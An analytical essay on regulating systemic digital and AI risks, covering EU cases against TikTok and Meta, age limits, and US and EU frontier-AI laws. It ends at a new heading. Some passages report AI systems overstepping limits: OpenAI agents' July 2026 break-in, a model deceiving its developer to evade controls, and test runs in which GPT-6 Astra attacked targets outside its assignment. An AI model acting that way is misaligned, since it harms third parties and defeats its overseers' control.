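On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess how its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations could harm users' physical and mental well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission argued that constantly rewarding people with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode", which can lead to compulsive use. It also accused TikTok of disregarding signs of such use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open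 it.

TikTok already offers screen-time tools and parental controls, but in the Commission's view, users can dismiss the tools too easily and the controls require time and skill from parents. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the basic design of the app, for instance by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommendations. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of the platform and said the company would challenge them by every means available (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

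The Commission's spokesperson supported the case with figures on use, recorded in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026). He said that TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, that it is by far the most used platform after midnight among children aged 13 to 18, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it. He also said that most of the 170 million users are children, which cannot be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18. The other figures may well be sound, but they measure heavy use, and heavy users could be distressed for other reasons.

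The case against Meta followed on 10 July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes similar complaints about both apps. The Commission added that Meta had disregarded how tuning formats such as short videos and stories for engagement could lead to compulsive use, and that tips and links on a separate "safety centre" page did not do enough. It wanted Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks, and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented".

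Meta replied that the findings did not properly account for the steps it had already taken. It pointed to its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to as little as 15 minutes a day (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). The maximum fine would be more than $12 billion, based on Meta's 2025 turnover.

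A month earlier, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University had tested Instagram's safety features for young people and found that 66% either did not work or were too hard for a young person to find. They also criticised how easily teenagers could dismiss time reminders. Meta answered that a reminder is supposed to leave the decision to the teenager, and that parents can set strict limits. The two sides disagree about the purpose of the reminders, but the other results are harder for Meta to answer, because a feature that teenagers cannot find does not protect them.

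Both cases depend on the difference between a population strategy and a high-risk strategy. Parental controls help children whose parents have the time and skill to set them up, and these may not be the children who need help most. A change to the default reaches everybody. Someone who likes infinite scroll could switch it back on, so the change demanded of Meta would restrict users' freedom only slightly. By Rose's standard, the Commission needs less evidence for the new defaults, which remove something, than for the compulsory breaks, which add something.

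### The case against the "For You" feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of drawing users into "rabbit holes". According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers this repeated exposure dangerous, especially to minors and vulnerable adults. Amnesty International, which campaigns for TikTok to change its design, had already reported such effects from its own research, as it notes in *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok's addictive harms* (2026).

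TikTok users can tap "not interested" on a video. The technology-law society SCL summarises the Commission's complaint that this may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to what users say they want. Suppose a feed gives each subject one point for every second a user is likely to watch, so diet videos score 40 and cooking videos score 15. If tapping "not interested" takes 10 points off diet videos, they still rank above cooking videos, at 30 to 15. People also watch things that upset them, so long viewing does not show that a user wants more.

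These invented numbers illustrate why the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and stop using viewing time to recommend videos. It also wants controls that are easier to find and use, and regular tests of the algorithm.

TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok also said that it removes content promoting eating disorders or self-harm and offers a feed without personalised content, Deutschlandfunk's *Tiktok widerspricht Vorwüfen der EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. But only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose that feed, a Commission official said, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure”*. That is about 340,000 of 170 million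 users. The low figure could mean that people prefer the personalised feed or that few know about the other one. It does little to support the Commission's case unless the second explanation is largely true.

Another official told journalists that the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. The proposed change would still not help everyone. A teenager with an eating disorder may search for diet videos and mark them as favourites, and a feed based on explicit preferences would keep showing them to her. Removing harmful videos or offering her help might matter more than changing how the algorithm weighs viewing time.

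### Where the cases stand

All three findings are preliminary. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) still described TikTok as "preliminarily found in breach". By the time of the "For You" finding, it had accused TikTok five times of breaking the DSA without fining it, although TikTok had settled one of those cases, on advertising transparency, by making commitments. The case against Meta was still open in September, when the Commission's spokesperson said there was "nothing satisfactory on the table" that would allow the Commission to close it.

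Eunews, a news service on EU affairs, reported those remarks after 52 members of the European Parliament had complained that American courts, where Meta had just settled with 48 states, were protecting children faster. The spokesperson replied that the American case had taken three years, while the Commission had reached its preliminary conclusions in two. The reply compares a finished case with an unfinished one. In the Temu case, the Commission took ten months to move from preliminary findings to a final decision. At the same pace, it would decide on TikTok's infinite scroll in December 2026, on Meta in May 2027 and on the "For You" feed in September 2027. But one case is not enough for a reliable forecast, and companies can challenge a final decision in court.

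The DSA would make people healthier only if feeds changed, people used them differently, and their sleep or mental health improved as a result, and a fine would not show that any of this had happened. The Commission could test for these effects by having a company introduce a redesigned feed in random order across the EU's roughly 240 statistical regions. Most of a teenager's friends live in the same region, so comparing regions would capture effects on whole groups of friends, which trials of individual users miss. Researchers could then use their right to access platform data to see whether night-time use fell first in the regions that got the new feed first.

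### Objections to the DSA

Critics have objected to the DSA's central term, "systemic risk", since before these cases began. Hacker and colleagues summarise several who complain that the law gives an open-ended list of risks without defining the term, which lets political pressure and bargaining with the platforms determine its meaning. Griffin argues that turning broad, value-laden ideas into specific measures always involves value choices and power struggles among regulators, companies, campaigners and experts. Kaesling and Wolf use environmental risks to show how hard it is to decide whether a harm is systemic or merely local.

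Critics also ask which system a company has to assess. A search engine with AI-written answers could cause harm through the AI model, the ranking of results, or the two together. Hacker and colleagues think a company must examine the combination, because a model's mistake becomes a different kind of problem when a search engine shows it to millions of people. They still think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the EU's AI Act, partly because the DSA does not limit the term to the most advanced technology.

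Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario's objection about incompatible answers, which they call the convergence problem, would still apply if the law contained a definition. Suppose three experts assess the same endless feed. An engineer finds that 7% of young users stay for more than four hours a day and reports a serious risk. A psychologist runs a trial of quitting the app, finds an average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations and reports a small risk. A lawyer concludes that the feed violates children's rights whatever its average effect. Each uses a sound method, and the company can publish whichever answer suits it.

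Palumbo worries on constitutional grounds that officials' decisions under the DSA have weaker democratic support than those of bank regulators. Bank regulators have fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators for systemic risk, whereas the DSA leaves the term vague and gives officials a lot of discretion. The DSA also sets no limit on, for example, hours of night-time use by minors, so a company cannot tell in advance when its feed has become safe enough.

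In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that the DSA provides a "clear framework", but that does not answer the critics. A better reply is that many laws rely on open terms, such as the "reasonable care" required of doctors and drivers, which courts have defined over many cases. A precise list of forbidden features would also soon be out of date, because platforms change weekly. This reply becomes more convincing as final decisions accumulate, and the Temu decision at least established that a company has to use evidence about its own service. But that decision was about chargers, so it gives platforms little guidance on what to do about their recommendations.

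The convergence problem may also matter less in practice than in theory. The engineer, the psychologist and the lawyer could all agree, for different reasons, that autoplay should be off by default at midnight, which is the kind of agreement Maas and Stix describe. They would disagree about a more drastic remedy, such as abandoning personalised recommendations, and there the objection still fully applies.

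#### Self-assessment by the company that profits

A company that earns money from time spent on its app has little reason to conclude that people spend too much time on it. The Commission accuses Temu, TikTok and Meta of overlooking information that would have counted against them in their assessments, which fits this worry. Defenders of the DSA can answer that nobody else has the necessary data, and that audits, data access and fines keep the companies honest, but the companies also pay their auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies that rated mortgage securities depended on fees from the banks that sold them, and they gave high ratings to many securities that later failed.

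Whether fines deter companies depends partly on how long cases take. Suppose a company with a turnover of €100 billion earns an extra €2 billion a year from infinite scroll. The maximum fine of €6 billion would cancel three years of that profit. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of receiving that fine, the expected cost is €3 billion, or 18 months of the extra profit. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in early 2024 and had not reached a final decision on addictive design nearly three years later. In a case that long, the company would earn more by keeping the feature until the case ended.

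After a Commission decision, the DSA allows periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. Here that would cost €5 billion a year at the maximum rate, far more than the feature earns. The threat is fairly weak until the Commission decides, so the 52 members of parliament have good reason to complain about delay.

#### Pressure on lawful speech

The US government has criticised the EU's platform rules as censorship and threatened tariffs over them, according to PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* (2026). The criticism has an obvious commercial motive, since many of the largest platforms are American, but the censorship it warns of is still possible. A company that fears a fine for harming "civic discourse" may delete lawful posts that a government dislikes, without any visible official order. The emergency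 measures against the "infodemic" in 2020 are a precedent.

The cases on addictive design largely avoid this problem. Disabling infinite scroll removes no post and favours no opinion. The "For You" case comes closer to raising the problem, because the Commission names subjects such as sadness and body image, which people may lawfully discuss and some post about to find support. But the changes the Commission wants apply equally to every subject, and a user who asks for videos about grief would still get them. A defender of free speech could accept all three sets of demands and still oppose the DSA's category on public debate.

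Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) also argues that the legal basis of the finding against Meta is contestable, and interprets the announcement mainly as strategy and symbolism. Bad publicity from a preliminary finding can put pressure on a company before any judge has considered whether the DSA allows the Commission to prescribe the design of a feed. If the EU's courts decide that it does not, the Commission would still have the duty to assess risks, but it would lose its most direct way of changing what users see.

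### Age limits

Australia introduced the world's first national ban on social media for children under 16 in 2025, and several European governments want to follow. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a similar law on 3 February 2026, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2026). The European Commission is preparing a proposal for a ban but had given no date for it by early September. Its president has described further action as a response to companies that fail to build in safety from the start. California has instead passed a law that stops social media companies from giving under-16s access to potentially "addictive features". Google, Meta and TikTok sued over the law in November, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

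The best argument for an age limit is that it lets a whole class leave together, as many of the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment wanted to do. A law would also commit them to staying off, which a voluntary exit does not. Those students were in college, however, so an under-16 limit would not have covered them. Teenagers would start using the same feed at 16, with no practice in resisting it. An isolated teenager might also lose the only group where she feels at home. Age checks burden adults too, because a platform cannot identify children without asking everyone else to prove or reveal their age.

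Governments can count some results of such a law within weeks, while the results that matter most take years.

| Result | What it would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms close many accounts | Companies are obeying the law | Whether children come back with false birth dates |
| Children spend less time on the banned apps | The limit changes behaviour | Whether they move to games, chatbots or smaller platforms |
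| Children sleep more and see friends more often | They use the time for something better | Whether their mental health improves |
| Distress falls further than in similar countries without a limit | The limit probably helps | Whether some other national change is responsible |

Measuring the last result requires a comparison, because young people's mental health can improve or worsen everywhere at once. If depression among Australian 14-year-olds fell from 20% to 17% in three years, while in similar countries it fell from 20% to 18%, the limit could account for about one point of the three-point fall. Even if researchers surveyed 10,000 teenagers in each place at the start and end, the margin of error on that one point would be about 1.5 points either way, so they could not rule out that the limit had no effect. Finding no improvement early on would not prove the limit useless either, since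 network effects may take years to fade.

If European countries set their limits in different years, researchers would have more comparisons and so a better chance of detecting an effect. A ban with a single EU-wide start date would protect children sooner in the slower countries, but it would remove the nearest comparison groups.

Age limits and the DSA's design duties also protect different people. An age limit does nothing for the vulnerable adults whom the Commission mentions in all its findings on addictive design, and it does not change the product. Changes to the feed would reach users of every age, but they leave children on the platform and depend on the company's cooperation. A government might reasonably want both, unless an age limit made it easier for companies to argue that the remaining users are old enough to look after themselves.

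### An international scientific panel

Proposals for a scientific panel on digital harm usually take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988. Volunteer scientists review published studies for it and state how confident they are in each conclusion, but it does no research of its own. Governments approve the summary line by line. This gives countries with very different interests a common account of the facts, although governments can press for weaker wording during approval.

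Some bodies already do part of this work for AI, including the UN's scientific panel and the experts who write the *International AI Safety Report*. The report leaves out most recommendation feeds, so it would not help a government decide what to do about infinite scroll. A minister can currently find a well-qualified psychologist to support either side of the dispute between Haidt and his critics. A panel with a wider remit could review the whole dispute and estimate, for example, how likely social media is to raise depression among teenage girls by more than a given amount.

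A panel that reviews published studies depends on the quality of those studies. Climate scientists measure temperatures with their own instruments, but much of the data on feeds belongs to the companies that run them. If companies withhold it, even a careful review would rest on weak evidence, and politicians might take the panel's low confidence as a sign that there is little danger. Researchers' access to data under the DSA would therefore matter more to the panel's work than who sits on it.

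A panel could show that it worked by publishing predictions before a law took effect and later comparing them with the outcomes. It might predict, for example, that an under-16 limit will probably reduce depression by between zero and two points within three years. If about nine in ten of the claims it made with 90% confidence turned out to be true, governments would have good reason to rely on it. Frequent mentions of its reports in speeches would not be evidence of its accuracy.

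### Programmes for resilience

Another approach is to make institutions better able to cope when digital technology fails or does harm. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports research on what it calls systemic safety, which means protecting the institutions and infrastructure that use AI rather than only improving the models. ITU's recommendations on backup power and offline procedures have a similar aim, as do the stress tests that Vredenburgh proposes for AI. The approach appeals to supporters of either framing, because a hospital that can work without its computers is better prepared for a cyberattack, a solar storm or a faulty AI model.

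To show that such a programme works, the people running it would need evidence that institutions recover faster or lose less after a failure, not counts of grants, workshops or published papers. Real failures are rare, so they would mostly need to stage them. They could enrol a random half of a region's hospitals in the programme, switch off an AI system in all the region's hospitals for a day without warning the staff, and compare the two halves. A safe version would use stored scans whose correct diagnosis is already known.

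Measures to build resilience can also do more harm than good. Suppose that clinicians find 78% of tumours with an AI aid and 70% without it, and that those who always use the aid slip to 66% when it fails. If they worked without it one day in five to keep in practice, they would find 76.4% of tumours on average while the aid was available and 70% when it was not. This would find more tumours overall only if the aid was out of action on more than about 29% of days, which no hospital would tolerate. Practising on stored scans outside working hours would protect the same skill without harming patients. Anyone proposing a resilience programme therefore has to show that it helps in a crisis and that this benefit outweighs any harm it does in ordinary times.

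## Remedies for single disasters: rules for frontier AI developers

People who hold the catastrophic framing mainly want to prevent failures, whereas resilience programmes limit the damage afterwards. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so supporters of this framing seek rules that bind those companies before anything goes wrong. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2025. The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes similar duties but describes the danger in terms closer to the systemic framing.

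### How three American states define a catastrophe

California acted first. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is lost or damaged. The harm has to arise from a "single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

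- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train it, including any later fine-tuning.

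Whether a developer must plan for a large fraud may depend on what counts as a "single incident". Suppose an AI system runs an investment scam with nobody supervising it and takes $5,000 from each of 300,000 people over a year. Theft by false pretence is on the statute's list, and the total loss of $1.5 billion is above the threshold. But the statute does not define "incident", so a court could treat either the whole scam or each theft as one incident. If each theft is a separate incident, the largest loss is $5,000, and the developer would not have to plan for such a scam as a catastrophic risk.

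MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The scam would clearly have counted as a scheme. Lawmakers later widened the definition by halving the casualty threshold, but they also removed the words that could have covered gradual harm.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage to property either. If a model set off a stock-market crash that destroyed hundreds of billions of dollars in share value, that loss alone would not make the crash a catastrophe under SB 53. Yet bankers originally used "systemic event" to mean a crash that spreads from one firm to the next.

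New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds, three kinds of conduct and "single incident" requirement as California's law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York added the single-incident wording in the amendment. Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

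Because the three laws share this wording, companies can work with one definition. The wording also makes the laws easier to apply, because investigators can establish when an incident happened, who was involved and how much it cost. But none of the three laws covers harm spread over years, whatever its total size.

### What the state laws require

The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. In California, such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects its models from theft. With each major new model, the company must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. It must also report regularly to the state on risks from models it uses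 only internally, which matters if a system might escape control before its release.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
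| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York has assigned oversight of AI developers to the department that regulates banks, and large developers will pay for that oversight.

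None of these laws sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Suppose two companies find that their new models double a novice's chance of making a pathogen. One promised in its framework to delay any such model, and the other promised only to review the test results. If both release their models, the first has broken the law, but the second may not have. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Publishing the frameworks discourages this, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare them, and the laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

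The penalties are also small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU's Digital Services Act caps fines at 6% of turnover, which would be $30 million for a company with the same revenue as the smallest one California covers.

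The reporting duty could miss some serious warnings. If somebody steals a model or a developer loses control of one, the event counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. It also counts as an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer would therefore not have to report a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 if it injured nobody, did less than $1 billion of damage and involved no such deception. People who hold the catastrophic framing expect smaller failures to come before a disaster, and this definition leaves out some of the failures they would most want to study.

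### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, beginning on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

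The company has to show the auditor all the material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It may make the auditor read them on its premises or forbid copying. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company has to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

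According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits test companies against their own standards. If a company promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model doubles novices' success in the laboratory, an auditor can check whether the company ran the test and added them, but does not assess whether doubling is a sensible threshold. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which raises the same doubt as under the Digital Services Act.

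New York's final law left out the audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. California also dropped audits from SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly explained that the audits in a draft of the bill would begin only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has given the industry two years less, and an auditor without enough expertise could approve a framework that a better one would question.

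Illinois passed its AI safety law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration to any state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's statute does not apply where federal law preempts it. Illinois will let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own, but only if the federal standard also requires comparable audits.

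### The EU's mixed approach

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services that companies build on a model. The Act's explanatory text mentions discrimination, disinformation and threats to democracy alongside biological weapons, and describes an event that could set off a chain reaction across a city. The dangers described in both framings seem to meet this definition.

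Whether a company has any duties, however, depends mainly on how much computation it used to train the model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the relevant "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms based on how many people use them, which is a fair proxy for diffuse harm. Training compute is a better proxy for unusual abilities than for reach.

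Compute is also an unstable proxy for capability. If developers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched after about three and a half years by one that took fewer than 10²⁵. The new model would fall below the threshold despite being just as capable. Hacker and colleagues add that a compute threshold may miss small systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch large ones that hardly anybody uses.

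Hacker and colleagues also object that the definition limits systemic risk to risks "specific" to high-impact capabilities. A strict reading would exclude almost every risk, because older models can also support cyberattacks or disinformation. A loose reading would cover harm from any ability that advanced models have, including writing text, and so would cover invented facts. Hacker and colleagues would prefer something close to the loose reading, but conclude that the law fits an intermediate one, in which the risk must be significantly greater with the most advanced models than with others.

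Under any of these readings, an older model may no longer count as "advanced" once better ones appear, so it may stop counting as a systemic risk even though as many people use it for the same purposes. The harm must also have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, a condition that fits financial losses better than injuries to dignity or democracy. Hacker and colleagues think a court could interpret the market broadly enough to include fundamental rights, but they want lawmakers to remove the condition.

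#### The four specified risks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these words into tasks. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page, the independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter call it a voluntary way for providers to comply with the Act. A company that signs and follows the code is presumed to meet the duties it covers.

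According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four "specified" risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the provider estimates how likely and severe the harm is and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider must add safeguards and reassess the model until every risk is acceptable. This goes further than the American laws, which mostly require a company to publish and follow its own procedure.

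Providers must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights. They must then develop scenarios of how each risk they identify could arise in the real world, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) makes clear that the chapter applies to models and not to the AI systems that companies build from them, although it acknowledges that context matters. The chapter would therefore be hard to apply to a hiring tool that discriminates because of how an employer set it up.

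### What the short list leaves out

Hacker and colleagues object that the code lists fundamental rights among its broad types of risk but omits them from the four specified risks, apart from a limited overlap with harmful manipulation. Providers can still include discrimination when they look for other risks, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that they will do so reliably. Providers that decide for themselves whether other risks exist have an obvious reason not to add to the four they must test for.

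They find a good case for treating discrimination as a systemic risk even under the Act's narrow definition. Studies disagree about whether bias grows with model size, and some training methods reduce it. But explicit bias persists in the latest models, implicit bias seems to increase with size in some model families, and people use advanced models more widely. They also count environmental damage as a systemic risk, because the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water.

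Before the code appeared, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) had identified a much wider range of risks in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They found 1,781 documents in three academic databases and kept 86 after removing duplicates and screening the rest. From these they derived 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk, such as dependence on a few providers, competitive pressure and the difficulty of recognising slow harm. The categories correspond to the code roughly as follows.

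| Category in the taxonomy | Closest specified risk in the code |
|---|---|
| Control | Loss of control |
| Warfare | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Security | Offensive cyber capabilities |
| Democracy; information | Harmful manipulation, in part |
| Discrimination; economy; environment; fundamental rights; governance; harms to non-humans; irreversible change; power | None |

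Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks usually build up gradually, like climate change, and are rarely one-off events. By that standard, the code puts most of its emphasis on the rare cases. But their taxonomy records what academics discuss, and they took no position on how plausible each risk is. Much of the literature had not been peer-reviewed, and they drew the categories from a rapid first reading. One category, "governance", covers failures of regulation, which are more a cause of harm than a kind of harm. The taxonomy is good evidence that the code covers a narrower range of risks than the research does, but it cannot show which of the missing categories should be added.

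#### The case for a short list

According to Hacker and colleagues, the code's negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal weight to harms more likely to happen soon. The broader approach would have made companies' duties less certain and their costs harder to calculate. With a short list, engineers know what to test and regulators know what to check. A regulator with limited staff may also do more good by examining four dangers thoroughly than by reading brief statements on thirteen.

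A defender can add that other laws deal with many of the omitted harms. The Digital Services Act covers discrimination on very large platforms, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses. An employer who uses a biased model to choose staff controls how it affects applicants, while only the developer can examine a new model for dangerous knowledge before its release. This division of responsibility is imperfect because developers can also test for bias, and an employer may be unable to correct it.

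Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the heaviest duties to large companies or advanced models. But they object that the AI Act builds this limit into its definition of systemic risk, so that a harm from an older model seems not to be systemic. They want the Act to define the risk broadly and state openly which models carry the extra duties. This would keep most of the practical advantages of a short list of regulated models, and regulators could not dismiss a harm merely because it came from an older model.

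Some critics they cite worry about the opposite problem, "risk theatre", in which a company can produce scenarios, tests and reports that look like strict control while the meaning of the risk remains unclear. A longer list would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

### Three cases under these laws

#### Emotional dependence on chatbots

If a million people became so dependent on a chatbot that they neglected friends and sleep, none of the three state laws on frontier models would apply, even if the harm were a hundred times larger. There would be no single incident, and the chatbot would not have helped with a weapon, committed one of the listed crimes or escaped anyone's control. OpenAI's figures on emotional attachment suggest that a million is a plausible number, although attachment is not always harmful.

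States have dealt with chatbots separately from frontier models. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, describes bills on companion chatbots and on AI in mental health treatment alongside those on frontier models. California's SB 243, also from 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, to remind users they know are children to take a break. MultiState reports that New York also has new chatbot rules. These laws address acute danger better than dependence that develops slowly in adults.

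Under the EU's AI Act, effects on public health can count as a systemic risk, but dependence on chatbots is not one of the four risks specified in the code of practice, so a provider would have to identify it on its own initiative. Tuning a chatbot to keep lonely people talking might amount to harmful manipulation, which is one of the four, though dependence can also develop without anyone intending it. The provider could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced models because people also grew attached to older chatbots. The regulator's best reply would be that newer models are much better at conversation and make such attachments more common, but researchers would have to show this.

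#### Help with a pathogen

If a frontier model gives a novice expert-level help with making a pathogen that could kill thousands, this meets every part of the three states' definition. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they assess and reduce this risk, which the EU's code also specifies. It is also the clearest example of a risk specific to advanced models, if they help attackers significantly more than older models do.

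One remaining gap in the laws is that the American definition excludes information publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A company could argue that every step appears in some journal or textbook, and a prosecutor could answer that no textbook corrects a particular person's failed experiment. Much would depend on studies like the one in Massachusetts, which test how much AI adds to what novices can find on the internet.

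An attacker might also use a model below the 10²⁶ threshold. A specialised biology model may not count as a foundation model, since a foundation model must learn from broad data and suit many tasks. California's legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation might then be necessary. State officials must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

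#### A flood of plausible falsehoods

If AI systems produced so many convincing false stories that people stopped trusting news and courts struggled to rely on evidence, the state laws on frontier models would again provide no remedy, because spreading falsehoods is not among the three kinds of conduct. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many state laws and proposals aimed at bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

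In the EU, the rules for AI-generated falsehoods depend on who produces them and where they appear. If a political campaign uses a model to deceive voters, the provider should already have assessed that danger as harmful manipulation. If the model produces falsehoods by mistake, Hacker and colleagues see only a "narrow road" to treating them as a systemic risk under the AI Act. Under the code, providers should consider a model's tendency to invent facts, but advanced models generally invent fewer. One study they cite found error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4.

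A model with a lower error rate can still make more errors in total. An old model that answers 1 million questions a day and gets 8% wrong produces 80,000 false answers. A better model that gets 2% wrong but answers 10 million a day produces 200,000. Its mistakes may also sound more convincing. A regulator could use both points to argue that the better model carries the greater risk, while the provider could answer that the increase comes from the model's popularity, not its capabilities.

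The Digital Services Act is more useful here because it covers effects on elections and public debate, however advanced the technology is. But it applies only when the falsehoods appear on a very large platform or search engine. Hacker and colleagues report that the Commission has considered designating ChatGPT's search function as one. The AI Act's explanatory text suggests that when such a platform contains an AI model, a proper assessment under the Digital Services Act will normally satisfy the AI Act too. This holds only if the company assesses the model and the platform together.

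| Case | State laws on frontier models | EU AI Act and code | Other laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on chatbots among a million people | Do not apply | Only if the provider identifies the risk itself | Chatbot laws in California and New York |
| Expert-level help with a pathogen | Apply | Specified risk | Ordinary criminal law for the attacker |
| Flood of falsehoods | Do not apply | Deliberate manipulation is specified, honest errors are doubtful | Digital Services Act on very large platforms and search engines |

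### What developers do voluntarily

#### Thresholds and tests

Several companies had safety frameworks before any law required them, and the California legislature called publishing one an industry best practice. Most are based on capability thresholds. The company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. The method suits dangers that depend on what one model can do. It does little about dependence on chatbots, which grows with ordinary use and does not come from any single ability.

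OpenAI used such a threshold on 1 September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the highest level and one that none of its earlier models had reached. The rating did not stop the release, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities.

Outside testing can show what such restrictions have to contain. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. These figures do not measure how often the released product would attack anyone, but they do show that the outcome depends heavily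 on safeguards the company controls.

#### Pledges to pause

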